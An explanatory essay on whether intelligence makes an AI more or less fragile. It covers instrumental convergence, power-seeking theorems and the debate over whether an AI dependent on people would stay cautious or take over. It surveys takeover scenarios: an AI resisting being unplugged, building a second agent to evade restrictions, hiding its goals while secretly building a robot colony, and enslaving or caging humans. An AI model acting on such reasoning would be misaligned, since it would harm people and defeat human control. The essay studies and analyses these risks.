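# Does Greater Intelligence Make a System More or Less Exposed to Fragility, Dependence and Risk?

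## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how greater intelligence affects the system that has it. Some expect a sufficiently capable AI to overcome whatever constrains it. Others think that even a brilliant machine would still need electricity, parts and people, would only partly understand those needs, and should therefore act cautiously. Forecasts of how dangerous such a machine would be to humans assume one view or the other. The underlying question is more general and also applies to a crow or a company. Does greater intelligence make an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) harder or easier to break?

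A very capable AI that runs in a large data centre needs power, cooling and replacement chips. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware in November 2026, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the whole city of San Diego draws. Epoch AI infers such figures from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling takes additional power. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that even a brief interruption in cooling can force the chips to slow down or shut off. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that the chips last five to seven years. Replacements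 must then come through a supply chain that has only a few key firms at each step and where much of the know-how is in engineers' heads.

AIs depend on many people besides the engineers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation between the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the writer Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of humans to sustain them. Lee points out that this number is hard to reduce because if some material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work that machines cannot.

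Suppose the AI's developers make it much smarter. It may predict which pump is about to fail, or design a chip that needs less cooling. It may also spread to more sites and rely on more suppliers and a growing amount of software that nobody, including the AI, has fully tested. It is not obvious whether the AI would then be safer.

### Terms

Intelligence, or capability, means how well a system finds actions that achieve its goals across many tasks. A newcomer to a foreign city who finds a flat, a job and a cheap place to eat within a fortnight has a lot of it. Power is actual control over resources, machines, people and institutions. The newcomer's landlord, who inherited the building, has more power but may be no more intelligent. An AI can likewise be capable without having much power. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Cotra imagines an AI that could maintain power stations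 by operating robots, while humans still do the work because nobody has handed it over. Superintelligence is capability far beyond the best humans at nearly every task. It is still bound by the laws of physics, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) includes that limit in its definition.

Dependence means needing something outside oneself to keep working. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that if no human could do farm work tomorrow, ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. If the machines disappeared and the people remained, yields would probably drop by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because each side needs the other. This is interdependence, where the failure of either side harms both. Self-sufficient AI would not need humans, because it would have the machines and industry to survive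 and multiply if every human died.

A system is fragile if a small or unforeseen disturbance does it great damage. Old fairy lights are fragile when one dead bulb darkens the whole string. The usual way of training a large AI model is fragile too, because every chip must be working at the same time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 100,000 chips at Meta, something failed every 18 minutes and the restart took 10, which left only 44% of the time for useful work. The paper's new design divides the chips into groups that can drop out and rejoin while the others keep working. Failures were no less frequent, but each stall shrank to 3 minutes and useful time rose to 80%.

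The hazard rate is the chance that something fails in one period, given that it has survived until then. The condition matters because a newborn girl has only a small chance of dying at exactly 95, since she may well not live that long, while a woman who has reached 95 has a substantial chance of dying within the year. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, traces this way of thinking to nineteenth-century insurers and compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which is true at one moment and can change in the next. Strictly, NIST uses the term only for things that nobody repairs. An AI is repairable if its operators replace its broken chips, so the only failure that should count is one from which it never recovers.

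Exposure is the total chance of serious loss from all the hazards a system faces. For example, a cyclist who avoids one bad junction by taking a route with eight fairly good ones faces less danger at each junction but may be more likely to be seriously injured over the year.

Conservative behaviour means avoiding irreversible or high-variance actions and leaving alone what one does not understand. For example, the new owner of an old house might keep a wall until she knows whether it holds up the roof. She need not be risk-averse, which would mean preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff, such as a certain £50 over a coin toss that pays £110 or nothing. An owner who was indifferent to risk would also keep the wall if a collapsed roof cost enough to repair.

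### Three questions that people often run together

Intelligence can lower the hazard from each dependency when an agent foresees trouble, repairs damage sooner or finds a substitute, as human engineers often do. At Meta, faulty computing units were once the leading cause of interrupted training runs. After staff studied how the units fail and isolated the bad ones, Salpekar and colleagues found that faulty units ranked fourth, causing 7.4% of interruptions. Their diagnostic software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately induced failures. It remains unclear how far such gains can go, and whether some hazards have a minimum that no amount of thought can reduce.

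Whether intelligence adds dependencies is a separate question. In the same Meta system, one class of connected devices caused a negligible share of interruptions in the previous version and 18% in the new one, though these shares do not show whether total interruptions rose or fell. The evidence is clearer for the wider data-centre industry. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that 50% of operators reported an outage with some real impact in the three years to 2025, against 74% in the 2020 survey. Many operators now use software that spreads work over several sites, so losing one site does less harm. This software also makes the whole system more complicated and may introduce weaknesses that nobody notices. Broken cables outside the operators' control have become the leading cause of publicly reported outages. Most of the largest AI sites are too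 new to have an outage record.

The question also concerns the agent's conduct, including whether knowing about its dependencies makes it cautious, and towards whom. A dairy farmer depends on her herd and takes great care of it, but the cows have no say in how she runs the farm. An AI could likewise guard its power supply carefully and treat the people who run it as equipment. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Takeover here means that an AI or group of AIs permanently removes human control over it. The usual worry is a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Such an AI could be cautious about its own survival without being considerate towards humans.

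### Adding up the hazards

Suppose that an agent faces *n* hazards in a year, that hazard *i* strikes with probability *pᵢ*, and that any one of them is enough to finish it. If the hazards are independent, so that one striking makes the others no likelier, the agent survives only by escaping every one. Its exposure is therefore

*E* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*) ≈ *p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*

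and the plain sum on the right is a good approximation as long as it is small. The multiplication goes back to the engineers of the German V-1 missile; NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, notes that some call it Lusser's law, after one of the pioneers of reliability. The addition is standard as well. By the rule in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter, the failure rate of a system in which every part must work equals the sum of the parts' failure rates.

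Tiny hazards add up quickly this way. If a network link fails on average once in five years, or about 43,800 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips with one such link each will lose a link roughly every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, similarly estimates less than half an hour to the first failure.

The table applies the formula to agents that differ in how many hazards they face and how large each one is.

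| Agent | Hazards | Yearly chance of each | Simple sum | Exact exposure | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1% | 10% | 9.6% | 37% |
| Halves each hazard, doubles their number | 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5% | 37% |
| Halves each hazard, triples their number | 30 | 0.5% | 15% | 14.0% | 22% |
| Cuts each hazard tenfold, triples their number | 30 | 0.1% | 3% | 3.0% | 74% |

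An agent that halves every hazard but triples their number is worse off. Halving each hazard lowers the total risk only if the number of hazards less than doubles. If the agent instead cuts each hazard to a tenth, it is better off even when their number triples. The answer therefore depends on whether hazards shrink faster than they multiply as intelligence grows, which is an empirical question.

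Real systems depart from the simple sum, most often because they have backups. If a data centre has two independent power feeds, each with a 1% chance of failing over some period, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. A 0.5% chance of a flood that disables both feeds would raise the chance of a blackout about fiftyfold. In a common-cause failure like this, one event disables several components together, including backups. Where there are no backups, a shared cause lowers the agent's exposure. If a single grid collapse caused all ten of the 1% hazards in the table's first row, exposure would be 1% rather than nearly 10%. Some hazards also change in response to what the agent does. For example, people who feel threatened by a machine may try to switch it off.

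### The two positions

Those who expect capability to win out argue that AI systems could far exceed human ability, and that a system that did so could replace whatever it depends on. Heninger and Johnson, who dispute this, say the common assumption is that such a system would have "practically unbounded" power. Many on this side add instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In the most extreme version, which AI Impacts quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, losing a conflict with such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* presents a milder version that does not require superintelligence. It argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and command more resources,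 and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

The rival position is that any agent, however intelligent, depends on systems it neither controls nor fully understands, and that its parts decay. An agent that grasped this would hesitate before any drastic act, because it could not be sure the act would leave those systems intact. AI Impacts applies this to an extreme case, arguing that an AI that killed all humans without first making sure it could run the grid and manufacture its own chips would be risking its future on untested skills. Some go further and think the lowest-risk course for such a machine would be to look after the other agents around it.

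### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence addresses all three questions. Decision models, which are simplified mathematical settings where an agent weighs a gain against a chance of ruin, can show exactly when holding back is the better choice for given odds and goals, but not which odds and goals a real AI would have. Mathematical and physical limits on prediction and control mean that some hazards cannot be reduced below a certain minimum. These limits do not determine how far today's hazards are above that minimum, which may matter more for a practical forecast than the minimum itself.

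Engineers and ecologists have studied whether fixing one weakness tends to create others in power grids, food webs and other systems. Their findings are mostly about the number of dependencies. Animals, people and societies have by far the longest record of living with such dependencies, but intelligence in nature comes with other traits, such as long lives and slow breeding, so it is hard to tell which of them helped or did harm.

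Experiments on AI models provide the most direct evidence. Researchers can give stronger and weaker models the same tasks and attacks and count the failures, or watch whether a model takes a drastic step when a milder one is available. These results cover only existing models and the situations somebody thought to test, and a model that behaves carefully in a test may do so for reasons unrelated to its need for electricity. An inventory of what current AI needs from power stations, factories and human labor shows how much dependence an AI would have to be careful about. The inventory will go out of date, since the companies that make chips and robots have strong reasons to automate the jobs on it.

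## The argument that capability overcomes constraints

The standard argument begins with what an AI would want, whatever its developers built it for. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the same few "drives" without being programmed to. He used the word for tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such a system would try to improve itself, keep its goals unchanged, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

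His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it can foresee being unplugged, it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would let it search more moves, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against stealing them.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects systems with a drive towards self-protection to harden their hardware, store data redundantly, and guard against intrusion and deception. He also expects them to keep copies of themselves in different places, because damage is usually local and losing one copy of many matters less. On this account, a more capable system is less fragile because it makes better backups.

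Omohundro expects systems to treat human restrictions as one more obstacle. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) suggests that if developers stop a system from editing its own code, it might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation. He also predicts that a system would study itself closely before changing its code, because a mistake could permanently alter its goals, but this caution would protect only the system's own goals.

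In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and listed five intermediate goals that almost any agent would find useful: survival, stable final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If that thesis is right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be wise enough to give up a foolish goal.

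Bostrom argues that a machine would have reason to keep gathering resources even without the desire for status that partly leads people to gather far more than they need. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and a surplus can always go into backup systems and defences. Even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

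Bostrom also describes conditions that weaken the thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather or use resources, or for one that competes with others of similar power. A dominant superintelligence that doubted its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. But Bostrom warns against relying on an AI's need for cooperation. An AI that works with humans because this helps it calculate more digits of pi will stop when it expects to calculate more by destroying them.

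Supporters expect convergence to become stronger as intelligence grows. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of chess engines: two very strong engines are likely to solve a problem in the same way, while two weak ones may reach different solutions because of their quirks. The philosopher Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument is incomplete without an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A mathematical model has to specify what this means, at least for the agent it describes.

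### A model in which extra resources never hurt

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built such a model at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. They divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step, region *i* is in a state *sᵢ*, and the agent takes an action *aᵢ* there. A fixed rule *Tᵢ* then gives the region's next state:

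new *sᵢ* = *Tᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *sᵢ*)

The agent also has a stock of resources, such as energy, materials or technology. It can divide as much of the stock as it likes among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Its next stock is whatever it left unassigned plus whatever the regions yield. Doing nothing requires no resources, so the agent always has at least one option.

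A utility function scores the final state of the universe by adding up the scores of the regions:

*U* = *U₁*(*s₁*) + *U₂*(*s₂*) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*)

The agent considers every plan that its resources allow and carries out one with the highest final score.

Extra resources therefore never harm this agent, because it can leave them unused and still do everything it could do before. Its set of possible plans never shrinks, so its best plan is at least as good as it was. The extra resources have positive value whenever they make possible a plan better than any it had before.

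The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will often take resources from such a region anyway. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and uses up none permanently, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as went into making it. If such a plan is compatible with what the agent is doing elsewhere, at least one of its best overall plans includes taking resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, all of its best plans include taking them.

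The proof of this stronger result starts with any plan that extracts nothing from the region. Outside the region, that plan can score no higher than the best result possible without the region's resources. A plan that extracts those resources and uses them scores higher outside the region and the same inside it, because the agent is indifferent to what happens there. The first plan was therefore not the best. The same reasoning works if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

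A small example follows the rules of the paper's toy universe. It has three regions (a workshop, a warehouse and a village), each with two plots of land. A plot can be in state 1, in state 0, or used up (X). Using up a plot is permanent and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 consumes one unit. The agent starts with no energy.

Both workshop plots start at 0, and each one that ends at 1 is worth 3 points. Both warehouse plots start at 1 and are worth 1 point each. The village has one plot at 1 and one at 0, and the villagers want both to stay as they are. The table shows the agent's best plan for three values it might place on a 1 in the village.

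| Value of a 1 in the village | Workshop at the end | Warehouse at the end | Village at the end | Score | Best score without touching the village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | X, X | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | X, 1 | 1, X | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 1, X | X, 1 | 1, 1 | 14 | 11 |

An indifferent agent uses up the whole village to improve the workshop, because otherwise it would have to sacrifice the warehouse. At a value of 2, it keeps the village plot it likes and uses up the other. At 5, it cares enough to convert the second plot to a 1, which the villagers did not want either. The agent does not leave the village alone at any value from zero upwards. The villagers would be safe only if it valued the arrangement they prefer.

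The same reasoning would apply to trade with the villagers. Some critics of Omohundro hold that cooperation is itself a convergent means because it benefits the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The agent in their model would take resources rather than trade for them once it could gain more that way.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

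- The agent knows what every plan would lead to and can compare them all, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe as being more or less omniscient.
- The agent is separate from its environment and from its resources. Nothing that happens in a region can damage it, unless the modeller adds a special rule for its death.
- Nothing decays in storage. Resources that the agent leaves unassigned are all still there at the next step, and the agent itself does not wear out.
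- Regions affect one another only through the resources they yield.
- Only the final state counts, so delays and temporary losses cost nothing.
- Other agents are part of the environment, and the agent can predict how they will react.

In *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, Alex Turner, then new to the field, wrote that he was surprised anyone had proved instrumental convergence even in a toy model, and that this made him slightly more worried about AI. He later worked on more general proofs.

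### What the theorems about power establish

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) uses Markov decision processes, a standard setting for reinforcement learning. In these, an agent moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Roughly, a state gives an agent more power if an optimal agent can expect more reward from there, averaged over many possible goals.

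Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by swapping a reward function's rewards between states in every possible way and counting each result as a goal. If one action's possible futures include a copy of everything another action offers, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many of these goals as the second.

For example, suppose an agent that shuts down stays in state A forever, while one that keeps running can settle in B, C or D. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. State A gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 a sufficiently patient agent keeps running.

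This result concerns optimal behaviour across an evenly shuffled collection of goals, but developers do not choose goals by shuffling, and training need not produce an optimal policy. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examined the formal arguments and, by Tarsney's account, found no strong support in them for worries about catastrophe.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looked for a version that needs neither regions nor a reward at every step. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and cares only about the final outcome. It has more power in one position than another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Its goals are random, to represent ignorance about them: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and it almost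 certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead one can do, and has other options too. Money and energy also fit it, with some idealisation.

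Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that other agents could exploit any agent that didn't. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all her money travelling from one to the next. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, and Bostrom points out that an agent that never meets a shrewd bookmaker loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs.

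Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Tarsney extended the idea of power to some of these choices, but he proved that no ranking of every possible position by power will reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth does better in the first position, because it can rule out the fourth, which would still have a 1/6 chance of happening in the second. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second position, where its chance of success is 1/2 rather than 1/3. So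 nobody can say which position an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky. The theorems are therefore most informative about agents that are already close to overcoming their constraints, but they do not show that an AI could get that close.

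### From wanting resources to doing without people

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a system with enough cognitive ability and a moderately good connection to the outside world would have little difficulty in reaching "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". If he is right, AIs would only temporarily need the tens of millions of people who, Cotra guesses, sustain them today.

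His first argument is that human ability is not an upper limit. After about a day of playing Go against itself, with no human games to learn from, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about the game. His second argument is that physics allows far better machinery than people have built so far. His usual example is nanotechnology, specifically microscopic machines that could run on sunlight and copy themselves from common elements. An AI with such machines could manage without chip factories or people to run power stations.

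The Go result shows that a machine can quickly outdo human knowledge in a game when it has the complete rules. It is weaker evidence about machinery that has to work in the physical world, where no one can supply a complete set of rules and experiments cannot be rushed. Critics used to raise a similar doubt, asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky replies that they ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind program, made great progress on the problem.

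In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that no longer needed people, and was completely indifferent to them, would not leave them alone. Although the sun holds much more energy than living things, the AI could take both. Even if it took only the sun's energy, enclosing the sun to capture its light would freeze the Earth. The AI would also have reason to fear that people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

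Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of land stores around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy and receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Burning everything alive on land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. In their model, any gain is enough to motivate an indifferent agent, but an agent that cared even slightly about humans might not think a gain of this size worth pursuing.

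Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He thought this more likely if AIs were fighting one another, or if a fairly weak AI could find no other way to secure itself. A very powerful AI could protect itself from humans using almost none of its resources. On this view, greater capability could give an AI less reason to kill people, even though it would make killing them easier.

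Soares replied that he was answering a narrower question, about an AI that does not care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, though it might then want to replace humans with a version it liked better.

Soares also makes a comparison with animals that illustrates what may happen to a weaker party that is no longer needed. He says that people keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people are fond of them. But people gave up horses only after they had engines, fuel and mechanics to replace them, and the point in dispute is whether an AI could find equally good replacements for people.

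Two works from 2025 restate the main argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's essay *The Problem* says that if AI smarter than humans arrives this decade, the result would be an unprecedented catastrophe. It also claims that once an AI can do a task at all, it very soon becomes far better at it than any human. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an earlier summary by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, makes the same prediction for any general AI that can do science and engineering.

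How fast this happens affects how long an AI would depend on people. AlphaZero improved very quickly, but earlier chess programs took much longer. Mac Hack was playing in human tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. If general intelligence took even a few years to go from roughly human to far beyond, the AIs of those years could be in the position Cotra describes, able to take over while still relying on people.

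## The argument that dependence should make an agent conservative

An AI that could take over but still relied on people for electricity and parts would put that supply at risk by attacking them. Some writers find this reassuring, as the novelist Samuel Butler did in 1863 in a passage that opens Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). He supposed that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on us as much as we depend on the lower animals. But people eat many of the animals they depend on, so the comparison is less reassuring than Butler suggested.

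Mark Neyer worked out a modern version of this argument in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022). He had worked on data-centre reliability at Google and calls himself an amateur in AI theory. He was responding to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model agent knows the outcome of every plan and never breaks down. Neyer claims that an AI without these advantages might be "extremely gentle because it doesn't want to kill itself accidentally". Even so, he does not think AI is safe, and he suspects that nobody can solve the problem of giving it the right goals.

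### Neyer's premises

The argument has seven steps:

1. An AI does not fully understand the world and cannot foresee everything its actions will lead to.
2. It needs continuous support from people and machines that it can only partly observe.
3. Its parts wear out, and any of them may break at any time. Unlike an animal's cells, they are unlikely to heal themselves.
4. Its main risk is therefore that it will break down and find nobody able to repair it.
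5. It cannot cheaply find out where its dependencies end. If it assumes too few, it may destroy something it needs and die. If it assumes too many, it only wastes effort on protecting things it could have done without. It should therefore err towards protecting too much.
6. Growing or copying itself brings new risks, because it then has more hardware to maintain and a copy may become a competitor.
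7. The safest strategy may therefore be to support the complex agents around it, including humans.

Neyer's main complaint about the toy model is that it leaves out ignorance, dependence and decay. Each is fairly harmless by itself. An agent could safely depend on many things if it knew exactly what it needed, and an ignorant agent could safely make mistakes if it needed nothing. An agent that could make new parts would have little trouble with worn-out ones. But an agent with all three problems can break, needs others to repair it, and may not know who they are.

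Neyer asks how an AI would understand the power plant that supplies it. Suppose it knows the plant well but doesn't know that one valve comes from a small firm abroad, or that a night-shift engineer has learned which alarm to ignore. It might outbid the firm for steel or frighten the engineer into leaving, and lose power months later without knowing why. In the toy model, the steel and the engineer would just be resources to use.

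Donald Hobson replied in a comment on the essay that the AI would understand the plant at least as well as Neyer does, and would keep it until it had a better source of energy, such as a fusion reactor maintained by robots. His reply answers the worry about the plant better than the worry about the valve. Still, an AI could read the maintenance logs and question the staff, so a more capable one would probably overlook fewer of its dependencies.

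Ignorance makes an agent cautious only if the agent knows that it is ignorant. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, described how ignorance could instead make an AI destructive. An AI whose only experience of growth was uploading itself to new data centres might fill every one of them. It would then have no computing power left to expand into, and it would have damaged people's ability to build more. An AI might also wrongly think it could run chip factories better than the present economy does, and wreck the economy by trying.

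### Copies, robots and patience

Neyer doubts that an AI could make itself safe by making copies. Two copies would receive different information and reach different conclusions, and each might decide that the other was damaged. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that he might not fully trust copies of himself but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. He could easily imagine being nice to them while betraying everyone else. Hobson suggested that three copies could settle disputes by majority vote. He also found the argument inconsistent, because it describes an AI that relies on humans with quite different goals yet fears an exact duplicate. Salosensaari thought Ngo's answer too quick, since an AI would have to check that each copy's goals still matched its own, which is much the same problem that people have found difficult with AI.

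Ngo is right to compare copies with humans, because a copy only has to be more reliable than a human. But a single cause can make many copies fail at once. In a follow-up essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, Neyer suggests that an AI might keep humans as a hedge because they face different dangers. For example, a solar storm could ruin electronics but leave people unharmed. This would give the AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to let them make decisions.

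Hobson expects decay to stop being a problem. He thinks the AI's reliance on human-made chips will be a weakness at first, but that it will quickly fix this by rebuilding itself from nanomachines with many backups and good self-repair. It might then put its chance of a breakdown at around 10⁻⁴⁰. He does not derive this number, and it assumes the AI already has the technology that would make it independent. Ngo more usefully asked for the strongest case that AIs will face a serious risk of breakdown until they invent some particular capability, and asked whether nanotechnology was the only one that would suffice.

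Neyer accepted that an AI could solve many of these problems, but he asked which solution would take the fewest resources and what risks came with building a new one. Humans are general-purpose workers who repair and reproduce themselves, run on about 90 watts, and can both unplug a fibre-optic cable and debug a neural network. At Google, Neyer had learned how hard it is to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. An AI that built robots to replace a working global supply chain would risk its survival to obtain something it already had, and would use energy that could have gone towards its goals.

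Hobson disputed the figures. People eat plants, and he puts photosynthesis at a tenth of the efficiency of solar panels, so supporting a human takes more energy than the 90-watt figure suggests. People also take years to train, need shielding from radiation and many chemicals, and cause trouble when mistreated. He added that an AI planning to send probes across the galaxy would not mind waiting. It could pose as the chief executive of a small robotics company, working remotely, and start a colony of self-replicating robots in an isolated place. The robots could take ten times as long as humans to do every job, provided they were reliable.

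Hobson's AI is at least as cautious as Neyer's. It does nothing drastic while it depends on people, but it uses that time to become independent of them.

Ngo made a similar point without relying on the secret colony. He thought Neyer had a good argument against "suddenly killing humans", but not against gradually replacing them through automation. Automation happens by default as machines become cheaper, and it reduces people's influence over the future, which suits an AI whose goals differ from theirs.

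Neyer accepted that this might happen, but argued in his follow-up that it might not be bad. If the cheapest and safest way to automate humanity over a century was to turn people into healthier, longer-lived hybrids of human and machine, he would welcome it. He was writing for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of extinction or a drastically curtailed future at 15% if AI with general human-level abilities arrived by 2070. He thought 5% was more realistic. A reader asked why the AI would replace people with better versions of themselves rather than with robots that did its bidding. The argument from dependence gives no reason to expect hybrids, because obedient robots would keep the AI running just as well.

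Neyer also proposed a warning sign, which was a sealed data centre where machines do all the repairs and the only things brought in are discarded consumer electronics. In 2022 he thought this was far off. Another reader pointed out that an AI would not need such a place before it attacked people, because it would only have to keep running until it had built its own industry. It could switch off many of its disk drives to save them as spares, and store more than three copies of its data. The chips, which are the hardest part to manufacture, usually outlast the fans, disks and capacitors. The reader thought a data centre might last a decade this way. If so, the lack of a fully automated data centre would not show that people were safe.

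### Needing workers and treating them well

Ngo also pointed out that many rulers who needed cheap labour enslaved people rather than treating them gently. Neyer agreed that this was a definite risk. He thought an AI would need a single world government to do it, because free countries would otherwise keep attacking its hardware elsewhere. He therefore regarded a push for world government as another warning sign, and a more likely one than the automated data centre. History gives little support for the idea that a world government would be necessary, since slave-holding states survived for centuries alongside states that did not hold slaves. An AI with data centres in many countries might be more vulnerable than those slave-holding states were, but it could also enslave people in some places and trade with people in others.

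A ruler who expects to live off people's work for a long time at least has a reason not to ruin them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines when humanity could avoid catastrophe despite being far weaker than an AI. Its bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

Human unpredictability can also support either conclusion. Neyer took it as a further reason to leave people alone, while the machine tried to stop them from fighting one another. A reader of the follow-up thought the biggest threats to an AI were that people would realise it had gone rogue or build a competitor, and that having to build its own mines and power plants would be a minor inconvenience by comparison. This reader expected the AI to keep people alive in something like a prison or a zoo, with no real power. An AI that depends on people it cannot predict has a motive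 both to protect them and to control them, and it could do both by keeping them captive.

A related hope is that an AI might avoid damaging anything that agents commonly need if it pursued all its goals only as means to something else. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* compares two cooks. One cares only about baking a single cake and would not mind if the oven melted afterwards. The other bakes the same cake to help a restaurant succeed, so they leave the oven working, the counter clear and the spare eggs where the other chefs can find them.

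But a critic observed in the discussion that the other chefs want the restaurant to succeed too. By the post's own account, a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The post's proposed solution is to build an AI with no ultimate goal, which would respect everyone's common needs. This is a proposal for designers, and gives no reason to expect such restraint from an AI with its own goals.

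### Killing everyone would be reckless

Jeffrey Heninger argues at AI Impacts that an AI could destroy itself by killing everyone too soon. His argument is narrower than Neyer's because it does not claim that an AI would look after people. He considers four objections.

An AI might work out how to run the grid and make chips without people. But Heninger thinks it could be confident of this only after practical tests, and even robots with hands as good as human ones would have to learn the particular skills. Running the tests first would give people a better chance of noticing, because an AI that is making semiconductors is easier to detect than one that is lying about its goals. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people who already have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant experts around the world, which is harder to get than that of a small, chosen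 group.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. He concedes that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI could do the same.

One critic complained that Heninger had overlooked obvious ways to reduce the difficulties by not trying to see the problem from the AI's side. The critic accepted that an AI seeking power would need the Earth to remain habitable for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Others note that an AI able to kill everyone in the same second would probably have secured its independence already.

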